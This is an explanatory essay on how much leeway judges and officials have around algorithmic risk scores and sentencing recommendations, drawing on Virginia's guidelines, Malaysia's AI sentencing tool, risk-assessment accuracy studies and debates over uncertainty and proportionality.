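# Human discretion around algorithmic estimates in sentencing and other high-stakes decisions

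## Algorithmic estimates in court and the leeway left around them

Courts, parole boards and public agencies in many countries start some decisions from a figure produced by a formula or computer model, but let a person decide otherwise. The figure may be a defendant's estimated chance of missing a court date, or a prison term. Designers of these systems rely on the figure for consistency and on the person for judgement, and the two aims conflict whenever a judge thinks the figure is wrong for the case.

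The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), an entry in an atlas of AI in criminal justice, describes one such case. A Malaysian court's AI sentencing system recommended a sentence, but the judge, who was not bound by it, imposed a heavier one. An appeal court then reduced the sentence without explaining why. The first judge may have noticed something about the offence that was not among the system's inputs, in which case the freedom to depart from the recommendation let the judge account for something the formula left out. Or the two courts may simply have disagreed about what such an offence deserves, and that freedom made the defendant's sentence depend on which judges heard the case.

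### Three kinds of algorithm

Some tools produce risk scores, which rank people by the estimated chance of a future event. One is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for those courts, explains the calculation. Staff award points for nine facts, such as age at arrest, pending charges and past failures to appear. Four of the facts count toward a score for missing court, seven toward a score for a new arrest and five toward a prediction of a violent arrest. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag", either present or absent. The scores don't specify what a court should do, so each locality has to write a table that matches them to conditions of release. The judge then weighs the result with everything else in the case.

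Other tools predict the sentence that judges usually impose. In Malaysia, a judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs, and the system returns a range based on sentences in comparable past cases. Because such a tool predicts past practice, even a perfect one would reproduce the habits of earlier judges, good and bad. Those judges may also have worked in a different region. The Malaysian system began in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, and when the judiciary extended it to the peninsula in 2021, its recommendations were still based on Borneo cases. China has similar systems. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists platforms there that propose sentencing ranges to courts and one that prosecutors use for sentencing recommendations.

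Sentencing guidelines written by a commission are rules for working out a sentence, and they need not predict anything. Minnesota created the first such commission in 1978, according to Berman's *Sentencing Guidelines*, and the federal government followed with a 1984 law. The first federal manual had more than 200 pages. Its user followed nine steps, which could be done by hand, to reach one of 258 boxes in a table, each with its own sentencing range.

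Sentencing guidelines can combine a description of past practice with policy choices and risk assessment, as Virginia's do. Under a state statute, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission based its first ranges on the time that similar offenders released between 1988 and 1992 had actually served. It raised those figures by 13.4%, cut off the top and bottom quarters and used the median as the midpoint. For violent offenders, however, the guidelines recommend terms up to six times longer than the historical ones as a matter of policy, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). For some nonviolent offenders, the calculation also includes a risk assessment.

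Departing from an algorithm's figure means different things depending on the kind of algorithm that produced it. A judge who detains a defendant with a low risk score is making a prediction about how that person will behave. A judge who departs from the usual sentence is treating the defendant differently from the way colleagues treated people who look similar on paper. A judge who goes outside a commission's range is deciding that its rule fits the case badly or is wrong.

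Most risk tools in use are short statistical checklists rather than machine learning systems. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found only one deployed system that relies on advanced machine learning, a parole tool in Pennsylvania. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes/no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker publishes little about how it works, also seems to be close to a weighted sum. Researchers who tried machine learning on the same task got mixed results, possibly because there are too few inputs to contain much hidden structure.

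### Figures, ranges and departures

Virginia's sentencing guidelines can illustrate the vocabulary. A man's worksheet there might give a midpoint of three years and a range of two to four.

- The *central figure* is the single output from which the decision starts. Here it is three years; with a risk tool it might be a score of 4 out of 6.
- The *range* is the span around the central figure within which a decision counts as following it, here two to four years.
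- A *departure* is a decision outside the range or against a recommendation. Five years would be one, and so would eighteen months.
- An *override* is a departure that reverses a yes/no recommendation or moves a person into another risk category, as when a judge detains somebody whom the tool marked for release.
- *Leeway* is all the room the judge has, inside the range and beyond it. A judge who chooses two years is using it, and so is one who chooses five.

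Virginia's judges may depart from the sentencing guidelines as they see fit if they give a written reason. In the year to June 2025, the *concurrence rate*, the share of cases in which judges followed the guidelines, was 81.4% of 17,867 cases. Judges went below the guidelines in 9.6% and above them in 9%. Judges who follow the guidelines can still move away from the midpoint of the recommended range. Where the guidelines recommended more than six months and the judge stayed within the range, 76% of sentences fell below the midpoint and only 7% fell exactly on it.

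"Departure" has a narrower meaning in American federal courts, where it refers to leaving the guideline range on grounds that the guidelines manual itself provides. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) reports that judges had for years preferred "variances", which rest on the general sentencing statute. On 1 November 2025, the manual dropped the separate step for departures and most of the departure provisions. Federal judges still sentence outside the range through variances, which are departures in the ordinary, wider sense.

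Two further measures of a risk score are *calibration* and *AUC* (area under the curve). A score is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% go on to have the predicted outcome. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not. If the outcome is missing court, an AUC of 0.70 means that the person who missed court ranks higher in 70% of such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score can do well on one measure but not the other. If 20% of all defendants miss court, a tool that assigns everybody a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because it does not distinguish between defendants.

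### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which gathered about 20 studies comparing experts' informal predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did as well as the experts or better in all but one study, and a later correction changed that result to a tie. Many of the rules were crude. The experts always had the data used in the rule, and in several studies they had additional information.

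Later reviews pooled many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert in 6% to 16%; in the rest, they were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage held regardless of the experts' experience. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, and the result held after accounting for weaknesses in the studies.

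These comparisons test a formula against an unaided expert, so they do not show whether judges who have seen a score should be free to depart from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the two questions separately because a tool can outperform judges and still improve nothing when judges receive it as advice. The comparisons also concern only prediction. Nobody later observes what the right sentence was, so no study of this design could show that a formula sets a fairer one.

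### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the classic argument for exceptions. Suppose an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the equation. It omits broken legs because they are so rare that the sample used to fit it contained none, and fitting the weights more carefully would not have helped. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a rare, decisive fact makes it plainly right to depart from the formula. An example in bail court is a defendant with a long list of arrests who has since had a stroke and cannot leave a hospital bed.

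People who are allowed to depart from an estimate when they see a "broken leg", a fact that the estimate omits and that clearly changes the prediction, find too many of them. A defendant's sullen manner may seem to a judge to be such a fact even if it has no bearing on what happens next. Other apparent exceptions are already included in the estimate. For example, a judge who adds time for a long criminal record that has already raised the score counts the record twice. Departures on such grounds, or on grounds that the judge never states, applies unevenly or never checks against results, are *unexamined judgements*.

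Unjustified overrides can quickly cancel the gain from justified ones. Suppose a formula classifies 700 of 1,000 hypothetical defendants correctly, and ten of its 300 errors are true broken-leg cases, in which the judge knows a decisive fact that the formula omits. A judge who overrides the formula only in those ten cases raises the number of correct predictions to 710. If the judge also overrides it in 100 other cases, based on cues unrelated to the outcome, the total falls to about 668, because the formula was right in about 71 of those cases and wrong in 29. A set of overrides improves accuracy only if more than half of them are right, even though they are made in cases where the formula is usually right.

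Some evidence suggests that the cues that persuade experts are often useless. The experts in the studies Meehl collected did not beat the equations even when they had extra information. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the material included clinical interviews, where one would expect a person to notice what a form leaves out.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the formula's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is *private information*, meaning facts in the case that the data do not contain, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as demeanour, tiredness and anything else that sways a judge but does little to help predict the outcome. Giving the judge leeway lets U and ε into the decision together. The judge may also weigh the same X differently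 from one day to the next, since g need not be as consistent as f.

### Reasons for leeway and the reason against it

The most practical reason for letting people depart from an algorithm's estimate is that it may leave out relevant facts. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the judge Abang Iskandar defends keeping the AI's recommendation non-binding because the system considers a handful of items, such as age and employment, which may not include what is unique to the case.

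*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often judges use information that is missing from the data. The researchers took more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they found all the simple decision trees (short chains of yes/no questions) that reproduced the decisions about as well as the best one did. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions matched none of these trees. The researchers then read the papers for a sample of these decisions. In each case, the explanation was an error in the data, charges outside the county that the data lacked, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. Private information is evidently common, and sometimes it is just the knowledge that the computer record is wrong. The study had no data on outcomes,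 so it could not test whether the magistrates used this information well.

An older argument for leeway is individual justice. For most of the twentieth century, American judges could choose any sentence within very wide limits. According to Berman, the official reason was rehabilitation, which required a term suited to the particular offender's prospects. The argument does not depend on rehabilitation, because punishment also serves purposes such as desert and deterrence, which a risk score leaves out. Mandatory minimum sentences, which fix a term by a single fact such as the quantity of drugs, give some idea of what happens without leeway. Berman argues that they regularly produce unjust results. They also shift leeway from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charge.

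Someone must also be accountable for the decision. A defendant can demand reasons from a judge and appeal against them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score but not treat it as decisive. Manchanda and colleagues do not take sides between rules and discretion, but they consider a human indispensable for recourse, because someone must be able to correct the outcome when the input is false or the algorithm fails.

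The law professor Simon Chesterman argues in BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) that legitimacy depends on how decisions are made as well as on their accuracy, and that "a judge should not outsource discretion to an opaque algorithm". Malaysia's Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines when courts in Kuala Lumpur began to use the sentencing tool, and that criminal lawyers had had no chance to comment. One defence lawyer in Sabah appealed after a judge followed the tool's recommendation, but thought that many colleagues would not mount a challenge, which would limit how much defendants benefit from a judge's freedom to depart from the tool.

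Nearly unlimited leeway has caused problems too. In the early 1970s Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, complained that nobody ever had to justify a sentence and that legislatures had left judges "wandering in deserts of uncharted discretion". Berman reviews studies from that time that found large differences between the sentences of similar defendants, and some traced part of the difference to race, gender and economic status. Frankel mainly blamed the lack of common standards rather than bad judges, because it left each judge to rely on a personal sense of justice, which made disparity inevitable.

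The Houston data suggest that magistrates still decide similar cases differently. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, magistrates were consistent with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not far from a coin toss. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. In bail decisions, most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

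The strength of this objection depends partly on whether the estimate is biased. Past arrests and sentences reflect the biases of the police and courts that produced them, and a formula fitted to those records can reproduce the same biases. Judges who always followed such a formula would treat like cases alike, but they might consistently treat some groups badly.

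## Establishing how precise the estimate can honestly be

A formula fitted to biased records errs in a consistent direction, but even an unbiased formula can give imprecise estimates. Anyone deciding how much leeway to allow around an estimate needs to know how imprecise it is and why. More data reduces only some kinds of imprecision, and a judge's closer look at the case helps with fewer kinds than one might expect.

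### How well the tools predict

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six tools that courts use before trial, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review range from 0.64 to 0.73.

In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of commonly used tools. They gave most weight to the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and were not written by the tool's developers. AUCs in those 16 ranged from 0.57, close to guessing, to 0.75. At the midpoint, 0.66, a tool comparing one person who reoffends with one who doesn't ranks the wrong person as higher risk about one time in three. Small studies and studies by the tools' own developers tended to overstate performance, so a court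 should be wary of a figure that comes only from the vendor. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 studies to have a high risk of bias.

They found no eligible study of the risk assessment that Virginia uses for nonviolent offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined that tool and built their own predictor to see whether a better one was possible. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

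A risk score can be useful even if it explains little of the variation in who reoffends. Suppose half of a group of offenders have a 23% chance of reoffending and the other half have a 37% chance. Knowing which half a person belongs to explains only about 2% of the variation, because most people in both halves do not reoffend. Yet the riskier half produces about 60% more reoffenders, so an agency that can supervise only half the group would do better with the score than without it. Stevenson and Doleac likewise found that both predictors sorted many defendants by risk, although it was unclear how much of this judges already knew.

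AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A court that relies on a tool's percentages also needs them to match actual reoffending rates, which is called calibration, and only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported it. Both tested Static-99, a ten-item tool for predicting sexual offending. In one study the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it predicted 1.3 times as many, though the margin of error included perfect calibration. If the larger error applied equally to everyone, a stated risk of 30% would correspond to a real risk of about 16%. A statistician with local data can correct an error like this for all defendants at once, but a judge who sees them one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

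### Where the imprecision comes from

Much of what determines whether someone reoffends happens after the hearing. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) describe violence as depending on a person's varying resistance to provocation and on provocations that arise partly by chance. The outcome may depend on whether the person is drunk or has a weapon within reach at the time. The same person could therefore become violent in one set of circumstances but not in another, and neither the judge nor the formula can determine in advance which circumstances will arise.

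Missing and badly measured inputs also make an estimate less certain. In Houston, the magistrates' papers contained charges and other details that were missing from the data. Facts that are recorded may be wrong, as when a clerk miscounts missed court dates. Some critics treat such scoring errors as additional to a tool's published error rate. Imrey and Dawid reply that the developers built and tested their tools on forms with the same kinds of mistakes, so the published results already reflect them. This is true only if local staff fill in the forms about as carefully as the developers' staff did. If they are less careful, the tool will perform worse than its published figures.

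Studies also use official records as a proxy for crime itself. The outcomes in Fazel and colleagues' studies included arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison, over periods from six months to more than ten years. A "risk of reoffending" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies an outcome and a period. Studies outside sentencing rely on official records too. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of tools for patients leaving secure hospitals, 47 of the 50 studies measured later violence by new offences or recidivism, usually as recorded in police or court databases.

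Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two districts commit a new offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a third in the other. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 10%. A tool fitted to those records can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest while it understates offending in both districts and shows a difference between them that does not exist. More records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting either error. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defend the tools but accept that bias in policing and charging gets into official records. They recommend also testing predictions against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports of what they did, and they note that a judge who relies on the same records takes on the same bias.

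The effect of model choice is harder to see, because a court normally has only one model. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) showed this effect with a medical example. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied every model to the same 100 patients. The models covered 594 combinations of choices on which competent teams might differ: regression or decision trees, the definition of tumour size, the treatment of missing values, and training data from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For each combination, they trained models on 100 different samples.

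When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training cases and 4 points with 10,000. When the other choices varied too, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 cases, and for one patient it was 99. Yet these were good models, with an average AUC above 0.9. With 10,000 cases and a 10% risk as the threshold for surgery, an average of about 11% of the models led to a different decision for a patient than the majority did. That share was only slightly higher with 400 cases.

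The larger training sets in this experiment were synthetic, and training a model on another city's data arguably goes beyond a difference in modelling preference. Court tools would give different numbers. But the mechanism is general, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. A defendant may be 24, a burglar, a first offender and employed, and each of those groups has its own rate of reoffending. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Two models that group people differently can both be well calibrated and still give the same defendant different risks.

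### One hundred people at 30%

If a well-calibrated tool estimates a 30% risk of rearrest within two years for each of 100 defendants, about 30 of them will be rearrested in that time.

The group's true rate is uncertain because the developers estimated it from a sample. If about 320 people in the sample had this score, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 25% to 35%. If the developers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Having four times as many people with this score would halve the width of the interval.

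Even if the developers used a million cases to establish that the rate is almost exactly 30%, a court would still not know which 30 of its 100 defendants would be rearrested. It would misjudge 70 of them if it treated everyone as a future offender, and 30 if it treated no one that way.

The group may also be mixed. All 100 people might have a 30% risk, or 50 might have a 10% risk and the other 50 a 50% risk, and the rearrest figures would look the same. Imrey and Dawid therefore call the 30% an "individualized" risk rather than an individual one, meaning the rate among people who resemble the defendant on the recorded facts. Giving a judge leeway can improve on the estimate only if the group is mixed, because then a judge with private information might be able to tell the safer people from the riskier ones.

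Confusion between these kinds of doubt kept a dispute going in forensic psychology for years. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (Hart, Michie and Cooke, 2007) examined Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item tool developed with patients released from a secure hospital in Ontario. In one VRAG category, 35% of 116 people had been violent again, which gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group. To get a margin of error for an individual, Hart and colleagues replaced 116 with 1 in the same formula and got an interval of 3% to 91%. The individual intervals for the other categories were about as wide and overlapped almost completely. Hart and colleagues concluded that estimates for individuals were "virtually meaningless" and that clinicians should use such tools with great caution or not at all.

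They illustrated the method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and otherwise wins. Over 10,000 deals, the interval for the player's share of wins is 74% to 76%. For a single deal, their method gives 12% to 99%. But the player's chance of winning the next deal is known to be exactly 75%, because three of the four suits win, and only the result is uncertain. The wide interval presents uncertainty about the result as uncertainty about the chance of winning.

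Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the number in the formula stands for the cases behind the estimate, so the formula is meaningless with 1 in its place. A sample of one could only yield a rate of 0% or 100%. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when all we know about a person is their category. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008), in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, made the more practical objection that someone must still decide whether to release the patient, and without the tool that person will use a less accurate method. Hart and colleagues answered that formulas had beaten clinicians in only about 45% of the studies in one well-known review, though most of the rest were ties.

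In 2013 Hart and Cooke tried a more orthodox method, logistic regression, on data from 90 sex offenders, and again got very wide intervals. Imrey and Dawid point out that these were really intervals for the rate among people with the same score, and that they were wide because the sample was small. Imrey and Dawid also reanalysed the VRAG data using the steady rise in violence from one category to the next. By Hart and colleagues' own test of overlapping intervals, the VRAG then separated five levels of risk instead of three.

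In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) uses a story about pennies to show how a group rate can guide a decision about a single case. Two sisters bet on whether the next coin from a jar will come from the Denver mint. After 111 draws, one sister's best estimate is that 17% of the coins in the jar are from Denver, so she values a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver coin at 17 cents. She may be unsure whether the true share is 12% or 25%, but the fair price depends on her best estimate.

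If a court may detain people whose risk is above 50%, it doesn't matter whether the true rate for a group is 25% or 35%. If the threshold is 33%, the difference matters, and more data might change the decision. Mossman and Sellke note that even then the sensible policy is to decide by whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

Hart and colleagues were right that no one can tell from a rate of 35% which people will be violent, and that some of the categories were based on very few cases. The VRAG's highest category, in which everyone had been violent again, contained only nine people.

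### Sentences with no exact right answer

A prediction of rearrest can eventually be checked against what happened, but a recommended sentence has no such outcome to check it against. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, notes that a programmer can train a model to predict rain using records of whether it rained on past days. Sentencing records show what judges imposed, not what would have been just. Thomsen argues that on several leading theories of punishment past sentences were too harsh, often by a wide margin, so a model trained on them would at best reproduce the injustice more consistently. Thomsen would instead have programmers write the rules from a theory of just sentencing.

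*Predicting Proportionality* (Chiao, 2018) defends training an algorithm on past sentences by giving it the more modest target of predicting what a judge in the jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence. Courts would first build a large dataset of past cases and their sentences. A judge would then enter the relevant facts of a new case and receive a "particularized snapshot" of how colleagues had treated similar ones. The judge would remain free to depart from it, would be encouraged to do so in highly unusual cases, and would give reasons. The new sentence would then go into the dataset.

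The proposal is attractive because its predictions can be checked against the sentences judges have imposed, even though judges disagree about what punishment is for. Chiao argues that the predictions are useful even while that disagreement lasts. They would also show judges how their colleagues sentence, and some disparity probably arises because judges don't know this. But if judges move toward the predictions and their sentences then become training data, the data will contain less and less independent judgement, and close agreement between judges and the algorithm will prove little.

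Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether bringing sentences closer together is an improvement when the average is wrong. Suppose the just sentence for an offence is one year, and five judges, each sentencing one offender, would give 2, 2½, 3, 3½ and 4 years. Together the offenders would serve ten years too many. If an algorithm draws every judge to the average of three years, the total excess is still ten years, because the time taken off the harsher sentences is added to the more lenient ones.

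The example depends on every judge being too harsh. If the just sentence fell within the range of the judges' sentences, agreeing on the average would reduce the total error. Agreement would also help in the original example if a third undeserved year is worse than a first, because it would shorten the longest sentences. Ryberg's objection is therefore strongest where a whole court system punishes too severely, as many theorists of punishment believe existing systems do.

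The same difficulty affects any comparison between two sentencing algorithms. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, considers judging them by how closely they match human judges. If bias leads a judge to give eight months where an unbiased one would give six, the algorithm that recommends eight scores higher on this test. It would be better to measure how close each algorithm comes to the best ethical theory of punishment, but philosophers disagree about which theory that is. A vendor's claim that a sentencing tool is "90% accurate" can therefore only mean that it resembles past practice.

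There may be no exact sentence to find. The legal scholar Norval Morris argued that desert sets only outer limits, within which other purposes such as deterrence or economy may determine the sentence. People can agree that ten years for stealing a bicycle is undeserved, but no principle shows that a burglary deserves 22 months rather than 26. On this view, the range around a recommended sentence may contain no true value, unlike the interval around a risk score, which surrounds a true rate that more data would estimate more precisely. Two judges who choose 20 and 28 months may both be within what desert allows. One can still object that similar offenders should receive similar sentences, but that is an argument about equality and does not show that either sentence was an error.

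*Preventing Undeserved Punishment* (McLeod, 2023) reports that Morris's approach has wide support in American law, but its critics say that ideas of desert are too elastic to limit anything. McLeod cites a 1980 experiment that gives them some support. Participants thought that an offender with a 20% chance of reoffending deserved roughly one to two years in prison, and one with an 80% chance nearly five to six. A risk score might therefore change the limit that is supposed to restrict how much risk affects the sentence. McLeod proposes that the judge set the maximum deserved sentence before considering any future benefit of punishment.

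### What a better model would remove

Researchers have begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict or propose criminal sentences. Their results help show which kinds of imprecision a better model would reduce.

A language model can read a case file directly, whereas a checklist needs someone to code the file first. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a system that extracts the factors relevant to sentencing from Chinese cases and predicts the sentence. Training it required another model to grade the extracted factors, so the researchers compared several candidates with three legal experts on 200 cases. The best candidate came closest to the experts' level of agreement with one another. Reading of this quality could recover many facts that are in case files but missing from the data, including some that now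 count as private information. However, the test covered only the factors, and the system still aimed to predict the sentence that a court had imposed.

A language model may add nothing to a prediction when it has no new information to read. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested one on data about defendants and their later recidivism. The researchers first predicted recidivism from the recorded variables with a conventional method that combines many decision trees. They then added the language model's predictions, which could draw on whatever the model had learned about crime in general. These predictions explained none of the variation that the first method had left unexplained.

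Language models can also introduce errors. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested whether the sentence lengths that models proposed were biased with respect to 25 labels describing the substance of a case and 40 describing its procedure. In one version of the analysis, GLM-4 showed bias on 9 of the 25 substantive labels and Phi-4 on 17. Both models are old, so these counts are weak evidence about current ones, but a court could run the same kind of test on any system it was considering buying. That analysis also relied on arbitrary values that another team could reasonably have set differently. To put all sentences on one scale, the researchers followed an earlier Chinese study and counted life imprisonment as 400 months and immediate execution as 600.

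A better model can reduce the errors that come from unread files and poorly fitted weights, and more data can narrow the uncertainty about a group's rate. Virginia's 3% could be exceeded, since a system that read whole files might find signals that coded records lack. Shared standards for building models would reduce the disagreement between them. These improvements would not make arrests a complete record of crime or make past sentences just, and anything that depends on events after the hearing would remain unknown.

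### "The figure is rough, so a person should adjust it"

Adjusting a rough estimate helps only if the person can tell whether it is too high or too low. This argument for leeway is missing that premise.

Suppose that half the defendants with a score of 30% really have a 20% risk and the other half a 40% risk, so the score is always wrong by ten points. If a judge adjusts the score by ten points, the error falls to zero when the direction is right and doubles to twenty when it is wrong. Statisticians usually square errors so that large ones count for more. The squared error is 100 (10²) with no adjustment, 0 after a right one and 400 after a wrong one. A judge who chooses the direction by tossing a coin therefore doubles the average squared error, and a judge must be right three times in four just to do as well as the unadjusted score.

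More generally, if the figure is wrong by *e* points and the judge moves it by *d* points, the judge must choose the right direction with a probability above 1/2 + *d*/(4*e*). For the five-point moves in the example, that threshold is 62.5%. The argument from roughness is partly right, because a given adjustment requires less skill when the error in the figure is larger. But the required probability is always above one half, so the judge always needs some ability to tell the right direction.

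Judges can correct for few of these sources of imprecision. Nobody can adjust for what will provoke a defendant next year. Judges are badly placed to correct a group's rate, because they see few cases of each kind and often never learn what happened afterwards. When two good models disagree about a defendant, a judge who sees only one estimate has no sign that the other model gives a lower risk. Judges may know that the police patrol one district more heavily, but that affects everyone who lives there, and the developers can correct for it more evenly than individual judges can. The main exception is missing facts about the case. A judge who knows that two of the recorded arrests belong to another man with the same name knows which way to correct the score.

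A tool's low accuracy does not show that a judge would do better, though it is sometimes offered as a reason to trust the judge instead. If 97% of the variation in reoffending is unexplained, a person may be able to predict some of it, but much of it may be unknowable to anyone at the time of the decision. Desmarais and colleagues add that a tool should be compared with unaided human judgement, which in a bail hearing may mean a few minutes with a pile of documents.

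Barreñada and colleagues conclude from the disagreement among their models that medical AI should inform decisions, not dictate them. In medicine, this holds even if doctors can't correct the risk estimate, because patients facing the same risk may differ on whether to have an operation, and a doctor can learn what a patient prefers by talking with them. A judge may similarly depart from a risk score because the law has purposes other than preventing crime. That can be a good reason for leeway, but the departure is then justified by a judgment about how much the risk should matter, not by the imprecision of the estimate.

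*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on how experienced college admissions officers respond to the arbitrary part of a score. The researchers worked with a selective American university that gave its officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models by the same method, training one on a single year of past applicants and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see for each applicant. The officers saw one number, with no margin of error, and did not know which model had produced it.

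Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. This estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so luck in the choice of model could still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

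If the true effect is close to zero, the officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them while allowing for small differences. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which. The experiment also does not show that officers corrected the models' mistakes, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. The university used the score only to direct attention and never as a cutoff. In Virginia, where a cutoff in the risk score triggers a recommendation, judges imprisoned defendants just below the cutoff less often than nearly identical defendants just above it. An arbitrary difference between two models is more likely to change the outcome in a system with such a cutoff.

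## Choosing the central figure and the width of the range

Even when the likely error in an estimate is known, someone has to choose the central figure and the limits of the range around it. Legislatures and sentencing commissions have based these choices on past sentences, fixed percentages and policy judgments, sometimes using all three in one set of guidelines.

### Virginia's ranges from past sentences

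Virginia's sentencing guidelines are based on its judges' past decisions. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Re-analysis of Virginia's Sentencing Guidelines and Midpoint Enhancements for Violent Offenders* (2022), a judge first decides whether to incarcerate an offender for more than six months. The judge then sets the length or, in milder cases, chooses between a short jail term and probation. Analysts fit a separate statistical model to each decision, usually using the latest five years of cases. For the length of longer terms, they use linear regression to estimate how many months a factor such as a weapon or an injured victim added to past sentences. Those estimates become points on a worksheet, one point per month. The total is the midpoint, and a table gives a range around it that should contain the middle half of past sentences for similar offenders.

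Two analysts build each model separately, then reconcile their results with colleagues. This guards against some of the arbitrary differences that Barreñada and colleagues found between reasonable medical models, though two analysts in the same office probably share many habits.

Race, education and employment never go onto a worksheet, whereas the Malaysian system takes occupation as an input. But the regression controls for characteristics such as age and gender when it estimates the weight of the legal factors. If judges had sentenced men more harshly than women, and men had used weapons more often, a model without gender would add part of the penalty for being male to the points for weapons.

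The decision to incarcerate needs a cutoff. In the new larceny guidelines that the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission proposed in 2025, the worksheet recommends no incarceration at 18 points and at least one day at 19. With this cutoff, it recommends incarceration for 63.7% of a sample in which judges had incarcerated 63.1%. The rates are close, but the worksheet could still recommend incarceration for many people whom the judges had not incarcerated.

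The meaning of the central figure also depends on how much of a sentence offenders serve. Before 1995, Virginia's guidelines recommended five years for a first-time seller of a drug such as cocaine or heroin, within a range of three to seven. Because of parole and time off for good conduct, someone with a five-year sentence served about ten months. When the state abolished parole, the commission rebuilt the ranges from time served, and the same offence got a midpoint of one year and a range of 7 to 16 months. An offender with a one-year sentence would still serve about ten months. Since the recommended sentence had fallen by 80% while the time served had hardly changed, a model that mixed sentences from the two periods would have produced meaningless results.

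The 13.4% that the commission added to past time served had a similar purpose. Prisoners could still earn up to 15% off, and the commission expected them to earn 13.4% on average. (Raising a term by 13.4% and then cutting it by 13.4% leaves it about 2% short, so the correction was slightly too small.)

### Increases fixed by statute

For people with a current or past violent offence, the legislature set midpoints higher than the data gave. The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission* chapter raised the midpoint by 100% to 500%, depending on the present crime and the earlier ones. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission states that these percentages did not come from an analysis of sentences.

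The guidelines for rape show how far the central figure moved from past practice. Under the parole system, a man with no violent record served about 5.6 years for rape. The statute added 125%, which made the midpoint 12.6 years. If he had an earlier violent felony, the midpoint rose to 22.3 years, or to 33.5 if the earlier crime carried a maximum of 40 years or more. An earlier violent felony therefore raised the midpoint by at least 77%, although in the old data it was associated with about one more year in prison, an increase of 20%.

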